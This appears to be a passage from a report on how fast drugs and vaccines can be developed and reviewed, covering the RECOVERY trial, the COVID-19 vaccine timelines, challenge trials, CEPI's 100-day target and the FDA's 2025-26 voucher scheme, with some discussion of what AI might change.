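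### RECOVERY's 89 days

In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19. Oxford researchers Martin Landray and Peter Horby designed RECOVERY, a trial of several existing drugs at once. They finished a draft protocol on 10 March and enrolled the first patient nine days later, according to REF 2021, a national assessment of British university research. Haynes, a member of the team, estimates in The Biomedical Scientist's *Which drugs work* that most trials take a year or 18 months to get that far.

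Researchers randomly assigned patients at 176 hospitals to usual care alone or usual care plus one of four treatments, including dexamethasone, a cheap steroid. The main endpoint was death within 28 days. The researchers kept the trial simple for hospital staff and used routine health records where they could.

Cho and colleagues call this kind of design a platform trial because researchers can test several treatments against a shared control group. Four separate trials would have needed four control groups. RECOVERY was also adaptive, meaning researchers could change it while it was running. *Dexamethasone Treatment for Covid-19, a Curious Precedent Highlighting a Regulatory Gap* explains that an independent committee reviewed the interim results and that researchers could drop treatments or add new ones.

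| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since first patient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Draft protocol finished | −9 |
| 19 March | First patient joins | 0 |
| 8 June | Recruitment for dexamethasone stops | 81 |
| 16 June | Researchers announce the result | 89 |

*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* gives the recruitment dates and the announcement date. By 8 June, 11,303 patients had joined the trial. It compared 2,104 patients who received dexamethasone with 4,321 who received usual care alone, according to *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19*. The University of Oxford's *Low-cost dexamethasone reduces death by up to one third in hospitalised patients* (2020) announced the result for patients with severe respiratory complications.

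Because the control group was twice the size of the treated group, the comparison needed about 14% more deaths than one between equal groups would have, but the other treatments could use the same controls.

The announcement came eight days after recruitment stopped, so the last patients could not have completed their 28 days, but this affected only a small share of all patients. *Two years on*, from the UK's public research funder, UKRI, reports that 10,000 people had joined by about the middle of May, and they had all passed day 28 by the announcement.

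The event formula shows why so few patients were enough. Suppose a quarter of untreated hospital patients die within 28 days and a drug prevents a fifth of those deaths. The trial again needs 844 events, but about 3,750 patients would have that many in four weeks of follow-up, whereas the 10,000 patients in the fracture example took 4.7 years.

If Haynes's estimate is right, RECOVERY also saved roughly a year to a year and a half by getting to its first patient in nine days. That is at least four times as long as it took to go from the first patient to the result. *Which drugs work* credits early preparation for the fast start, including a training video that showed hospital staff how to ask patients for consent.

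The trial also had advantages that most drug developers lack. Dexamethasone was an old drug with well-known side effects, so it didn't need phase I and II trials, and hospitals could already get it. The epidemic filled the wards with suitable patients. RECOVERY is therefore a good guide to how fast doctors can test an existing drug against a common, deadly disease, but not to how fast companies can develop a new drug.

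The trial was also useful for ruling out treatments. On 5 June the researchers announced that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that prominent public figures had promoted, had no clinical benefit. The trial produced three major results in its first 100 days.

### Could trials take one year?

In a 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that most clinical trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Amodei replied that trials would become much faster, "but not infinitely fast", and Patel then asked him to suppose that they took a year. Teslo attributes the one-year figure to Amodei, but in the transcript it comes from Patel.

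Later in the interview, Amodei said he expects AI to produce many drugs that are clearly safe and effective, and fears they will get stuck in an approval process designed for drugs that barely work and often have serious side effects.

Teslo replies that people who make this argument confuse a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. Only about 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed, and better design could raise that share. But hospitals would still have to recruit patients, companies would have to satisfy regulators, and everyone would have to wait for the outcome. Teslo also doubts that AI can predict success with near certainty soon, because it is trained mostly on laboratory and animal data. Better predictions require more data from people, which come from trials.

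The event formula has no term for how likely the drug was to work before the trial, which supports Teslo's point about the chance of success. A company that is 99% sure its drug prevents a fifth of fractures needs the same 844 events as one that is 10% sure. Regulators could ask for less evidence from the trial when the earlier evidence is strong. If they accepted a 20% risk of a false positive instead of 5%, the trial would need 528 events and take 2.9 years instead of 4.7.

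However, the formula includes the size of the effect, so Amodei has a stronger case than Teslo acknowledges. The table is again for 10,000 patients and an assumed yearly risk of 2% without treatment.

| Events the drug prevents | Events needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,786 | 20 years |
| 20% | 844 | 4.7 years |
| 30% | 330 | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 88 | 7 months |

If AI makes drugs much more effective, and not only more likely to work, it will greatly shorten event-driven trials. A placebo-controlled trial of a drug that prevents half of all events could show a benefit in seven months, even for a fairly rare outcome. Once the first excellent drug is on sale, later drugs may have to be tested against it, and their trials could become very long. A seven-month trial would also miss harms that appear later.

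A one-year trial of a drug that prevents only a fifth of events would need the 94,000 patients calculated earlier. Osteoporosis trials cost roughly $50,000 per patient. At that rate, the trial would cost $4.7 billion, although following patients for less time would reduce the cost.

A single phase III trial could therefore plausibly finish within a year if the drug is very effective or the outcome comes quickly. Taking a drug through all three phases in a year is much less likely, since recruitment for one trial now takes 16 months and the gaps between trials add about 20 more. Companies and regulators could shorten these waits, but a better drug alone would not.

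Raising the success rate from 10% to 30% would still be valuable, because companies would need to put only three or four drugs into trials, instead of ten, for each one that reaches patients. That would free hospitals and patients for other trials. But if AI also produces far more candidates, those hospitals could become busier, and recruitment could take longer. Amodei fears a similar backlog, although he expects it in the approval process.

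### AI-designed drugs so far

The first sizeable results from AI-designed drugs show a higher success rate but no gain in speed. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small drug companies' programmes that used AI with similar programmes that didn't. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in phase I, substantially more than the others. In phase II they did about as well as the others, and too few have reached phase III for a useful comparison.

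Roland cautions that the group is relatively small, because it includes only programmes whose use of AI the institute could verify. Companies that adopted AI early may also be better run or better funded. Success rates across the industry have not changed.

Most of these programmes used AI to design a molecule against a known target in the body. This may explain the pattern, because a well-designed molecule is more likely to be safe and to behave as intended, which is what phase I tests. Phase II depends more on whether the target matters in the disease, which a better molecule can't change.

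If the comparable programmes succeeded in phase I half the time, a rise to 75% would lift the overall success rate from 10% to 15%, assuming nothing changed in later phases. Companies would need about seven candidates instead of ten for each approved drug, but each drug would take as long to develop as before.

IQVIA, which sells services to companies running trials, expects AI to help find patients and shorten the gaps between trials. But in 2025, recruitment times and gaps both grew. AI may have kept them from growing more, but IQVIA's figures don't show whether it did.

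### Faster starts and combined phases

Countries can speed up early trials by changing who has to approve them. In the United States, a company needs approval from an ethics board before a phase I trial and normally has to apply to the national regulator too. In Australia, an ethics committee reviews most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial. Teslo reports that Australian hospitals can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast. The figure comes from informal interviews with industry leaders, so it is rough.

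Halving the time to start one trial has little effect on a ten-year programme, but it helps more when researchers learn through several small trials in a row. Suppose each trial takes 7.5 months, the median for phase I, and starting it takes six months in one country and three in another. Three consecutive trials then take 40.5 months in the first country and 31.5 in the second.

Hospitals can also prepare faster under the existing rules. *Accelerating start-up cycles in investigator-initiated multicenter clinical trials* describes a coordinating centre that set hospitals in 13 trials between 2019 and 2024 a target of being ready to enrol patients within 90 days of receiving the protocol. The median in the older heart trials was 171 days, so meeting the target would save almost three months.

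Some companies plan phases II and III as one trial, which could save more time because they don't have to stop, set up again and recruit from scratch. In Cho and colleagues' data, the median combined trial took 22.1 months, about as long as a phase II or phase III trial alone. Two separate trials of median length would take almost 46 months, plus the gap between them. The actual saving is probably smaller, because researchers may choose the combined design mainly for diseases with quick outcomes.

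A combined trial is also riskier because the company has to commit to a dose, an endpoint and often the hospitals before it has the full phase II results. A wrong choice can waste a much larger trial. The makers of the COVID-19 vaccines accepted similar risks when they overlapped their trial phases.

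## The COVID-19 vaccines, developed in eleven months

The American company Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese authorities published the genetic sequence of the virus. The FDA, the US drug regulator, authorised the vaccine 340 days later. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech started after Moderna but won authorisation first, in Britain, 326 days after the sequence was published. Older vaccines had taken five to ten times as long, according to *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI is a partnership of governments and philanthropies that funds vaccine development.

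### From sequence to authorisation

Both vaccines contain messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells that receive the mRNA make the spike, the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to attack the spike. Researchers can design the mRNA on a computer from the virus's published genetic sequence, without a sample of the virus.

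The table counts days from 11 January 2020, as CEPI does. Most of the early dates come from Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020) and BioNTech's *Project Lightspeed*.

| Day | Date | Moderna | Pfizer–BioNTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 January | Sequence published | Sequence published |
| 2 | 13 January | Design finished | – |
| 16 | 27 January | – | BioNTech starts its programme |
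| 27 | 7 February | First batch for human use made | – |
| 44 | 24 February | Batch released and shipped | – |
| 65 | 16 March | First volunteer | – |
| 66 | 17 March | – | Pfizer joins |
| 103 | 23 April | – | First volunteer |
| 198 | 27 July | Phase III starts | Phase II/III starts |
| 269 | 6 October | – | First data go to the EU regulator |
| 326 | 2 December | – | British authorisation |
| 335 | 11 December | – | US authorisation |
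| 342 | 18 December | US authorisation | – |

Design took less than 1% of Moderna's 342 days.

| Stage of Moderna's project | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch | 25 | 7% |
| Testing and releasing the batch | 17 | 5% |
| From release to first volunteer | 21 | 6% |
| From first volunteer to phase III | 133 | 39% |
| Phase III and review | 144 | 42% |

Designing the vaccine instantly would have brought it forward by two days. BioNTech's design time is harder to isolate, because the company took four candidates into human trials and did not choose one until July.

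### Earlier work on coronaviruses and mRNA

The two-day figure excludes years of earlier research. The spike protein changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has beforehand. Scientists studying the related viruses SARS and MERS had already learned how to lock the protein in that shape, so Moderna and its partners at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) could make the same change to the new virus's spike.

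Moderna had also practised on earlier vaccines. Its Zika vaccine took ten months, a company record, according to Boston Magazine's *The Untold Story of Moderna’s Race for a COVID-19 Vaccine*. Before the new virus's sequence appeared, Moderna and NIH had agreed to use the virus for a timed dry run. Moderna's *mRNA-1273 delivered from Company’s cGMP facility in 42 days from sequence selection* (2020) announced that the company had released the first batch six weeks after the design was ready. If the Zika figure covers the same steps, experience saved more than eight months. According to CEPI, Moderna could also reuse safety data from animals given its earlier vaccines.

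### Where companies saved time in 2020

CEPI compared the COVID-19 vaccines with ordinary vaccine projects. Some of the rows overlap, so the savings don't add up to a total.

| Work | Usual time | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| First batches for trials | Several months | 1 week (BioNTech) |
| Phase III | 26–48 months | About 4 months |
| Preparing trial data for analysis | 3–6 weeks | 22 hours (Pfizer) |
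| Filing and review | 12 months | Less than 1 month |
| Gaps between activities | About 12 months | Less than 3 weeks |

Overlapping the early phases saved about six weeks. Moderna ran separate phase I and phase II trials and took 19 weeks to get from its first volunteer to phase III. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several candidates and doses in parallel and took 13 weeks. Moderna gave its first injection 38 days before BioNTech, but both vaccines entered phase III on the same day.

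The gaps shrank because companies let their experts decide on incomplete data, without waiting for the next committee meeting. Moderna's teams met the chief executive every day. Pfizer used AI-based software to clean the trial data as they arrived, which probably saved three to six weeks at the end.

Trial networks were ready too. Pfizer had worked since 2011 with ICON, a company that runs trials, and enrolled 30,000 people in 54 days, or about 17,000 a month. The osteoporosis companies above recruited 500 to 1,000 a month. NIAID, the US institute that developed a vaccine with Moderna, had assembled its Coronavirus Prevention Network from existing trial networks. Its announcement, *Phase 3 Clinical Trial of Investigational Vaccine for COVID-19 Begins* (2020), directed volunteers to that network.

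High infection rates then produced the cases the trials needed. Companies also looked for places where the virus was about to spread. AstraZeneca, which made the vaccine designed at Oxford, ran trials in South Africa and Brazil when cases in the northern hemisphere were low.

Regulators saved time with rolling review, in which a company sends each part of its application as soon as it is ready. BioNTech and Pfizer began sending data to Britain on 9 October, a month before they knew whether the vaccine worked. British officials authorised it 54 days later. If the officials had waited for the final results, which arrived in the second half of November, and had then needed the same 54 days, they would have authorised the vaccine in mid-January, about six weeks later than they did.

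Companies also made doses before they had results. AstraZeneca signed its first manufacturing agreements in April 2020 and began commercial-scale production in early summer, during phase II. Moderna planned to increase its factory shifts from ten a week to 21. Governments and CEPI carried part of the risk. CEPI paid for Moderna's first batch, and Pfizer (2020) notes that the US government reached an agreement for doses in July, the month phase III began.

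This at-risk manufacturing shortened the wait between authorisation and the first injections, though it didn't bring the trial results forward. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) were ready to deliver doses to Britain immediately. CEPI estimates that running the manufacturing steps in parallel can save about two months.

### Waits that remained

Moderna still needed 42 days to make, test and release its first batch. That included the standard sterility test, which takes 14 days because any germs in the sample need time to grow.

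Volunteers received their second dose after 21 days in Pfizer's trial and after 28 in Moderna's. The immune response to a vaccine takes 14 to 21 days to develop fully. For its main result, Pfizer counted infections only from seven days after the second dose, so a volunteer's infection could not count until 28 days after they joined, however many people the trial enrolled.

Researchers then had to wait for infections. Pfizer's final analysis rested on 170 infections among about 43,000 people, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group. By the event formula, 88 infections would be enough to show that a vaccine that prevents half of all infections has some effect. The FDA also wanted to be confident that the vaccine prevented at least 30% of cases, which takes more infections to show.

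The FDA required safety data covering a median of two months after the last dose. If Pfizer's first 30,000 volunteers joined at a steady rate, half would have joined by about 23 August, had their second dose by 13 September and reached two months in mid-November. DCAT Value Chain Insights' *The Path Behind Pfizer’s and BioNTech’s COVID-19 Vaccine* reports that the companies announced efficacy above 90% in November, reached the safety milestone later that month and then filed. The safety rule therefore delayed the filing by a few weeks at most, because most of the two months passed while the companies were waiting for enough infections to measure efficacy.

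### Could the vaccines have come months earlier?

Moderna had its first doses on 7 February 2020. How much of the rest of the year was avoidable depends on what evidence regulators should have demanded.

If phase III results were needed, the vaccines could have been developed only modestly faster. CEPI calculates that a project combining the best practice of every developer would have taken 250 to 300 days, 26 to 76 days less than Pfizer and BioNTech took. CEPI calls this an improvement of 15–25%, but 300 days would be only 8% shorter. The largest savings would have come from making the first batch sooner and starting phase III as soon as the early data allowed.

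Vaccines could have come much earlier without the wait for phase III results, and in some countries they did. China authorised Sinopharm's vaccine for emergency use on 22 July, 133 days before Britain authorised Pfizer's, and Russia followed with Sputnik V on 11 August. Both countries relied on data about safety and immune responses. CEPI writes that these early approvals caused no evident harm.

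That outcome was partly luck. The German company CureVac also developed an mRNA vaccine based on the spike protein, but it prevented only about half of infections in its phase III trial. A regulator that had approved it in 2020 based on the antibody response would have learned this only after millions of injections.

If the vaccines had been authorised earlier, fewer doses would also have been available at first, because large-scale production had barely begun in July 2020. Even so, a small supply could have protected many nurses and nursing home residents, for whom the balance of risk and benefit was best.

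### Deliberately infecting volunteers

A human challenge trial could have given regulators evidence of efficacy without the long wait for infections to accumulate. Researchers vaccinate some volunteers, give others a placebo, and then expose all of them to the virus. If half of the unvaccinated volunteers became infected and the vaccine prevented 90% of infections, researchers would expect 15 infections in a placebo group of 30 and one or two in a vaccinated group of the same size. If they exposed the volunteers a week after the second dose and watched them for two weeks, they would have a result six weeks after the first dose.

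Supporters argue that healthy young adults should be free to accept a small risk for the benefit of others, as living kidney donors do. In a pandemic, a vaccine that arrives even one month earlier could save many thousands of people.

Britain set up such a trial, but too late for the first vaccines. The government's Vaccine Taskforce commissioned a consortium in early 2020, as Christopher Chiu of Imperial College London recounts in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. The first of 36 volunteers began the study on 6 March 2021, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*. By then Britain had been vaccinating people for three months. The first results appeared in early 2022.

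The volunteers were healthy, aged 18 to 30, and had never been infected or vaccinated. Researchers put a very low dose of virus into their noses and kept them in isolation for at least 14 days. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* describes single rooms at the Royal Free Hospital in London, kept at low air pressure so that the virus couldn't drift out.

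The researchers in this study wanted to establish a safe way of infecting people and to follow the immune response from the start, and they didn't test a vaccine. *Human SARS-CoV-2 challenge uncovers local and systemic response dynamics* covers 16 of the volunteers. None had a serious adverse event, and six developed a sustained infection. At that infection rate, a placebo group of 30 would have about 11 infections, which is still enough to recognise a very good vaccine.

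An expert group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) set out the main objections in *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group*. The virus could kill, it spread easily, and doctors had no "rescue treatment" to stop a mild case from becoming severe. The group also warned that researchers can't simply extrapolate a result from healthy young adults to older people, who were in much greater danger. Researchers could have compared antibody levels in vaccinated people of different ages, but that evidence would have been indirect. A trial with 60 people can't reveal rare side effects, so regulators would still have wanted safety data from thousands of volunteers.

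Manufacturing is another possible limit. Proof of efficacy in August helps few people if companies have few doses to sell then. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* therefore recommends investing in production processes before an outbreak, to take as much of this work as possible off the critical path. Still, an early result would have been of some use to manufacturers, who could have used their factories to make the vaccines that performed best.

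Preparation was the decisive problem for COVID-19 challenge trials. The British team took about a year to go from commission to first volunteer. A challenge trial that was ready in early July 2020 could have reported in mid-August, almost three months before Pfizer. CEPI also concludes that challenge models can help in an outbreak only if scientists set them up much faster.

### The 100-day target

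In 2021 the G7 and G20 governments backed CEPI's goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days. The 100 days start when scientists recognise a pandemic threat and end when the vaccine is ready for its first authorisation and for production at scale. On day 100 of the COVID-19 schedule, 20 April 2020, Moderna had been testing its vaccine in people for five weeks, and BioNTech would begin three days later.

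| Days | Planned work |
|---|---|
| 1–30 | Adapt an existing prototype vaccine and make the first batch |
| 31–90 | Test safety and immune response in a rapidly growing group |
| 91–100 | Complete the regulatory review |
| After 100 | Vaccinate people at highest risk and continue to measure efficacy |

CEPI doesn't expect to fit an ordinary phase III trial into 60 days, and estimates that it would need at least 250 days with such a trial. Most of the difference comes from letting regulators authorise the vaccine for people at high risk on the basis of immune response, much as they now accept bone density in place of fractures. Proof that the vaccine prevents disease would come later.

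The plan also depends on work done before the outbreak. Fewer than 30 virus families cause disease in humans, and CEPI wants prototype vaccines for the most threatening of them. It hopes researchers will find early signs of protection in the blood, so that they don't have to wait two or three weeks for the full immune response. A vaccine that needs only one dose would save several more weeks.

CEPI's *What will it take?* reports just over 2 million recorded COVID-19 cases worldwide in April 2020 and almost 70 million in December. Modellers estimate that having vaccines within 100 days could have saved more than 8 million lives, according to allAfrica's *CEPI Launches Global Plan to Secure the Future*. Such estimates depend heavily on how many doses would have been available in the first months.

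### The target in a real outbreak

A vaccine that already exists can reach people quickly. *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing* reports that health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine within ten days during the 2024 Marburg outbreak in Rwanda. A 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo was a harder test of the plan because there was no approved vaccine against its cause, Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the better-known Zaire type of Ebola.

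*100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* (Lurie and Kelland, 2026) describes CEPI's response. The Serum Institute of India took 14 days to make enough vaccine substance for the first trials. Researchers vaccinated the first volunteers 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time it had taken in the West African epidemic of 2014–16. CEPI's plan allows only 30 days for this stage, and the delay left researchers little time to collect data on the immune response by day 100.

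The Congolese authorities declared the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak on 15 May, according to Xinhua's *First vaccine targeting Bundibugyo Ebola virus enters efficacy trial in DR Congo* (2026). By 29 November the country had recorded 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths. The first vaccine designed for the virus entered an efficacy trial the next day, 199 days after the declaration. The two COVID-19 vaccines entered efficacy trials on day 198, counted from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence rather than the declaration of an outbreak.

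The Ebola vaccine trial, called Tumaini, had enough doses and infections, but its researchers vaccinate "rings" of people who have been in contact with a confirmed patient, so they depend on health workers to find those contacts quickly. CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026) gives the stock of the Bundibugyo vaccine as about 620,000 doses, all made before anyone knew whether it worked. The trial began in October with Ervebo, the existing vaccine against the Zaire type, and had only four rings in place in early November, when WHO experts recommended adding the new vaccines, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances*. Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reports that many new cases were still appearing among people no one had been monitoring.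 WHO expects results in early 2027.

Lurie and Kelland, who work for CEPI, also blame slow funding. In August CEPI was still looking for $128 million to keep its programme on schedule. It has kept the 100-day target for 2027–2031 and is asking donors for another $2.5 billion. The United States has cancelled more than $700 million for Moderna's bird flu vaccine, and CEPI has replaced $54.3 million of it, according to Business Standard's *Anti-vaccine sentiment threatens pandemic preparedness* (2026).

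*The critical role of artificial intelligence and bioinformatics* suggests that AI may cut parts of vaccine discovery from months to days, but that laboratory tests and trials will still be needed. For a virus as well understood as the coronavirus was in 2020, AI could save at most two days of design. It could contribute more before an outbreak, by helping to design prototypes for neglected virus families and to find those early signs of protection.

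### Why chronic diseases are different

A company with an osteoporosis drug could adopt some of the methods of 2020 by merging trial phases, submitting data as they arrive and making decisions faster. Removing 12 months of gaps would shorten a ten-year programme to nine years.

The trials themselves would be much harder to speed up. At the rate in the fracture example above, 43,000 patients would produce 170 events in under three months, but most trials of drugs for chronic diseases would need many more events, because few of these drugs come close to the efficacy of Pfizer's vaccine, which prevented about 95% of infections. Suitable patients are also harder to find than volunteers for a COVID-19 trial, which almost any adult could join. Patients may take these drugs for decades, so two months of safety data would not be enough.

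At-risk manufacturing is also less attractive. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, so a company that built a factory for each one would waste most of the factories. In the pandemic, governments could justify the waste. CEPI cites an estimate of $28 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2025, an average of almost $400 billion a month, so getting a vaccine a few weeks earlier could save more money than many unused factories cost.

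Regulators also moved staff to the COVID-19 vaccines and gave them priority. They can't do this for every new drug, just as a chip factory can't make every lot a hot lot.

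## Regulatory review of drugs and nuclear reactors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on most drugs with a new active ingredient within a year of receiving the application. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 23 months to give TerraPower a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming. Since 2025 the US government has pressed both agencies to decide much faster, and in some cases they have. Those faster decisions help show how much of a review officials need for reading and how much they spend waiting for something else.

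### From application to decision

An application for a new drug contains the results of every trial, the animal and laboratory studies, a description of how the company makes the drug, and a proposed label. It can run to more than 100,000 pages. FDA staff have 60 days to check that nothing essential is missing, a step called filing. By day 74 they tell the company about any problems they have noticed.

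Doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists then read their parts of the application at the same time. They often repeat the company's calculations on the raw data, and they send the company questions as they go. Meanwhile, inspectors visit the factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. In difficult cases, the FDA may ask outside experts for advice at a public meeting. In the last weeks, the agency and the company settle the wording of the label, which tells doctors who should take the drug and what to watch for.

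The table gives the targets for a drug with a new active ingredient. The last row covers the voucher scheme the FDA started in 2025.

| Route | Filing check | Review after filing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60 days | 10 months | 12 months |
| Priority | 60 days | 6 months | 8 months |
| National priority voucher | 14–21 days | 1–2 months | 1½ to 2¾ months |

For other applications, such as a new use of an old drug, the ten-month or six-month target includes the filing check. This is why FDA Law Blog's *FDA's New Priority Voucher Pilot Program Has Landed* gives a range of six to 12 months for ordinary reviews. The targets come from an agreement in which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review and the FDA commits to meeting the targets for 90% of applications. If a company sends a large amount of new data during the review, the FDA can extend its deadline by three months.

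When the FDA refuses a drug, it lists the faults in a "complete response letter". The company can correct them and apply again, and the FDA then aims to decide in two or six months, depending on how much has changed. The company usually takes longer than that to make the corrections. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks et al., 2014) followed 302 first applications from 2000 to 2012. The FDA approved 151 of them at the first attempt and another 71 after one or more resubmissions, with a median delay of 435 days for those 71.

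Of the drugs that eventually won approval, 68% did so in the first review cycle. The FDA's drug centre reported first-cycle approval for 84% of the new drugs it approved in 2023 and 74% of those it approved in 2024. These shares leave out drugs that never won approval, so a new application's chance of first-cycle approval is lower.

Regulatory review takes up a small part of a drug's development time. For the successful drugs described earlier, it took 1.3 of 10.5 years, or 12%, including any second review cycle. Cutting a review from 12 months to two would shorten development by about 8%.

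### Reviews in two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the head of the FDA, announced a voucher scheme to decide on selected drugs within one to two months. To qualify, a drug has to serve one of five national priorities, which the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists as responding to a health crisis, delivering innovative breakthroughs, meeting large unmet medical needs, moving production to the United States, and increasing affordability. Companies can't sell these vouchers, unlike the older priority review vouchers.

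Much of the work shifts to the period before the review clock starts. According to FDA's *FAQs*, a company must send its manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the complete application, or 120 days before if the agency expects to inspect factories abroad. The FDA also recommends using no more than two or three factories. With 60 days of preparation included, the whole process takes 104 to 141 days, which is closer to four months than to two but still much faster than a standard review.

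After reading the application, the review team presents its findings to a council of senior officials. The council votes on a recommendation, and the FDA describes the vote as non-binding.

| Drug | Filing to decision | Voucher to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentin XR, an old antibiotic | Under 2 months | 54 days | Approved |
| Hernexeos, lung cancer | 44 days | 112 days | Approved |
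| Tecvayli with Darzalex, blood cancer | 55 days | 80 days | Approved |
| Wegovy, higher dose, obesity | 54 days | 133 days | Approved |
| Foundayo, obesity | 50 days | 146 days | Approved |
| Otarmeni, genetic hearing loss | – | 189 days | Approved |
| Bizengri, bile duct cancer | – | 3 days | Approved |
| Bitopertin, a rare blood disorder | – | 120 days | Refused |

The figures in the middle column come from BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) for Augmentin, the agency's own announcements for Hernexeos (FDA, 2026) and Foundayo (FDA, 2026), the unofficial tracker *CNPV Dashboard* (2026) for Tecvayli, and RAPS's *This Week at FDA* for Wegovy. The Wegovy count starts at submission. CSPI (2026), an American consumer group, calculated an average of 102 days from voucher to approval for the first seven approvals. That average includes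 Bizengri, which got its voucher three days before its approval, so the voucher can't have done much to speed up the review. Excluding Bizengri, the average is 119 days.

Eli Lilly's pill Foundayo is the most informative case because it was the first drug in the scheme with a new active ingredient. The FDA approved it on 1 April 2026, 294 days before the ordinary deadline of 20 January 2027. That deadline falls 12 months after submission, so the agency must have dated the complete application to about 20 January 2026 and decided in 71 days. Lilly had announced its submission by 18 December, so the company waited 104 days from that date.

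At least 294 of the 365 days in the standard schedule were therefore unnecessary for this application, provided that the review was as thorough as usual. A priority review would have had a September deadline, so this review saved less than six months compared with the FDA's existing fast route. The saving was probably smaller for some other voucher drugs. Ryan Conrad, a former FDA official, said in Axios' *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (2026) that some reviews of older drugs would not have taken ten months anyway.

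Reuters, citing internal documents, reported in January 2026 that the FDA had delayed decisions in four other reviews. Reviewers of bitopertin doubted whether a secondary measure in its trials, the time patients could spend in the sun without pain, was statistically sound evidence. They also considered whether a change in the blood could support approval instead, and whether people might abuse the drug. The FDA rejected bitopertin in February.

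The FDA had planned to decide by 21 November 2025 whether to approve a new use of Tzield, a diabetes drug made by Sanofi. It postponed the decision after reports of serious side effects, including a death the agency considered related to treatment. It approved the new use in June 2026, almost seven months late.

By November 2026 the FDA commissioner's voucher program had largely stopped. Wingrove and Abutaleb's Reuters report, *La FDA aurait mis en suspens le programme de bons d'achat*, counts 22 vouchers and about a dozen approvals, several of which came at least eight months sooner than they otherwise would have. No drug has received a voucher since Makary left in May, and the council no longer meets. One source told Reuters that companies could still apply but that their applications did not progress. The FDA disputes this, and is quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program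 reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* as saying that work on the pilot continues and that staff are still meeting their commitments to voucher holders.

Nine drugs are still in the scheme, and Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* warns that they may return to the ordinary timetable. One is a psilocybin treatment for depression from Compass Pathways, which completed its application three days before the Reuters report.

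The FDA has continued to review some drugs quickly without the council. It approved Rasonque, a drug for pancreatic cancer, on 26 August, a little over a month after accepting the application, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. The council never examined Rasonque, but the drug had a priority review and belonged to an older scheme in which cancer specialists start reading results before the application is complete. Most of the speed may therefore come from seeing data early and from staff attention, neither of which requires the FDA to involve political appointees.

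### Disputes over evidence and independence

The FDA maintains that voucher drugs must meet the same legal standards as any others. Aaron Kesselheim, a professor at Harvard Medical School, replies that the agency can't do the same detailed review in one to two months and lacks the staff to try. In *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, Perrone (2026) cites an anonymous source involved in the review of Lilly's pill, who said that important chemical data seemed to be missing and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. A spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, declined to discuss the details.

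A faster drug review fits the same amount of staff work into fewer weeks. Suppose ten reviewers each need 300 hours for an application. Over ten months, that is about seven hours a week each, which leaves most of the week for other drugs. Over two months, it is about 35 hours a week, so the reviewers can do almost nothing else and their other applications have to wait. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, makes this point in Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. CSPI cites press reports that the dermatology division had to work exclusively on bitopertin and still asked for more time.

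The FDA was already short of staff. Perrone reported that a fifth of the drug centre's staff had left within a year. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes shortages that were still affecting companies in November.

Critics also doubt the scheme was independent of politics. According to CSPI, ten of the 22 vouchers went to drugs from companies that had made pricing deals with the White House, and the FDA gave no public reason for 13 of the 22. Congress never voted on the scheme. Perrone reports that two senior officials declined to sign approvals under it because they doubted it was legal, and that staff reviewers had no vote. But Dan Troy, the FDA's chief lawyer under George W. Bush, thinks the law gives the commissioner wide freedom to reorganise reviews.

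In the best-documented case of intervention, a senior official held a drug back, whereas most critics had feared that political appointees would push weak drugs through. According to an FDA memo described in BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many uncomfortable* (2026), Tracy Beth Høeg, then acting head of the drug centre, objected to Tzield at four meetings, although the review team believed that its benefits outweighed its risks and the council favoured approval. Sanofi reportedly asked to leave the scheme. Høeg may have been right about the risks, but her intervention slowed a fast review, and companies can't plan around a decision that depends on who holds a particular post.

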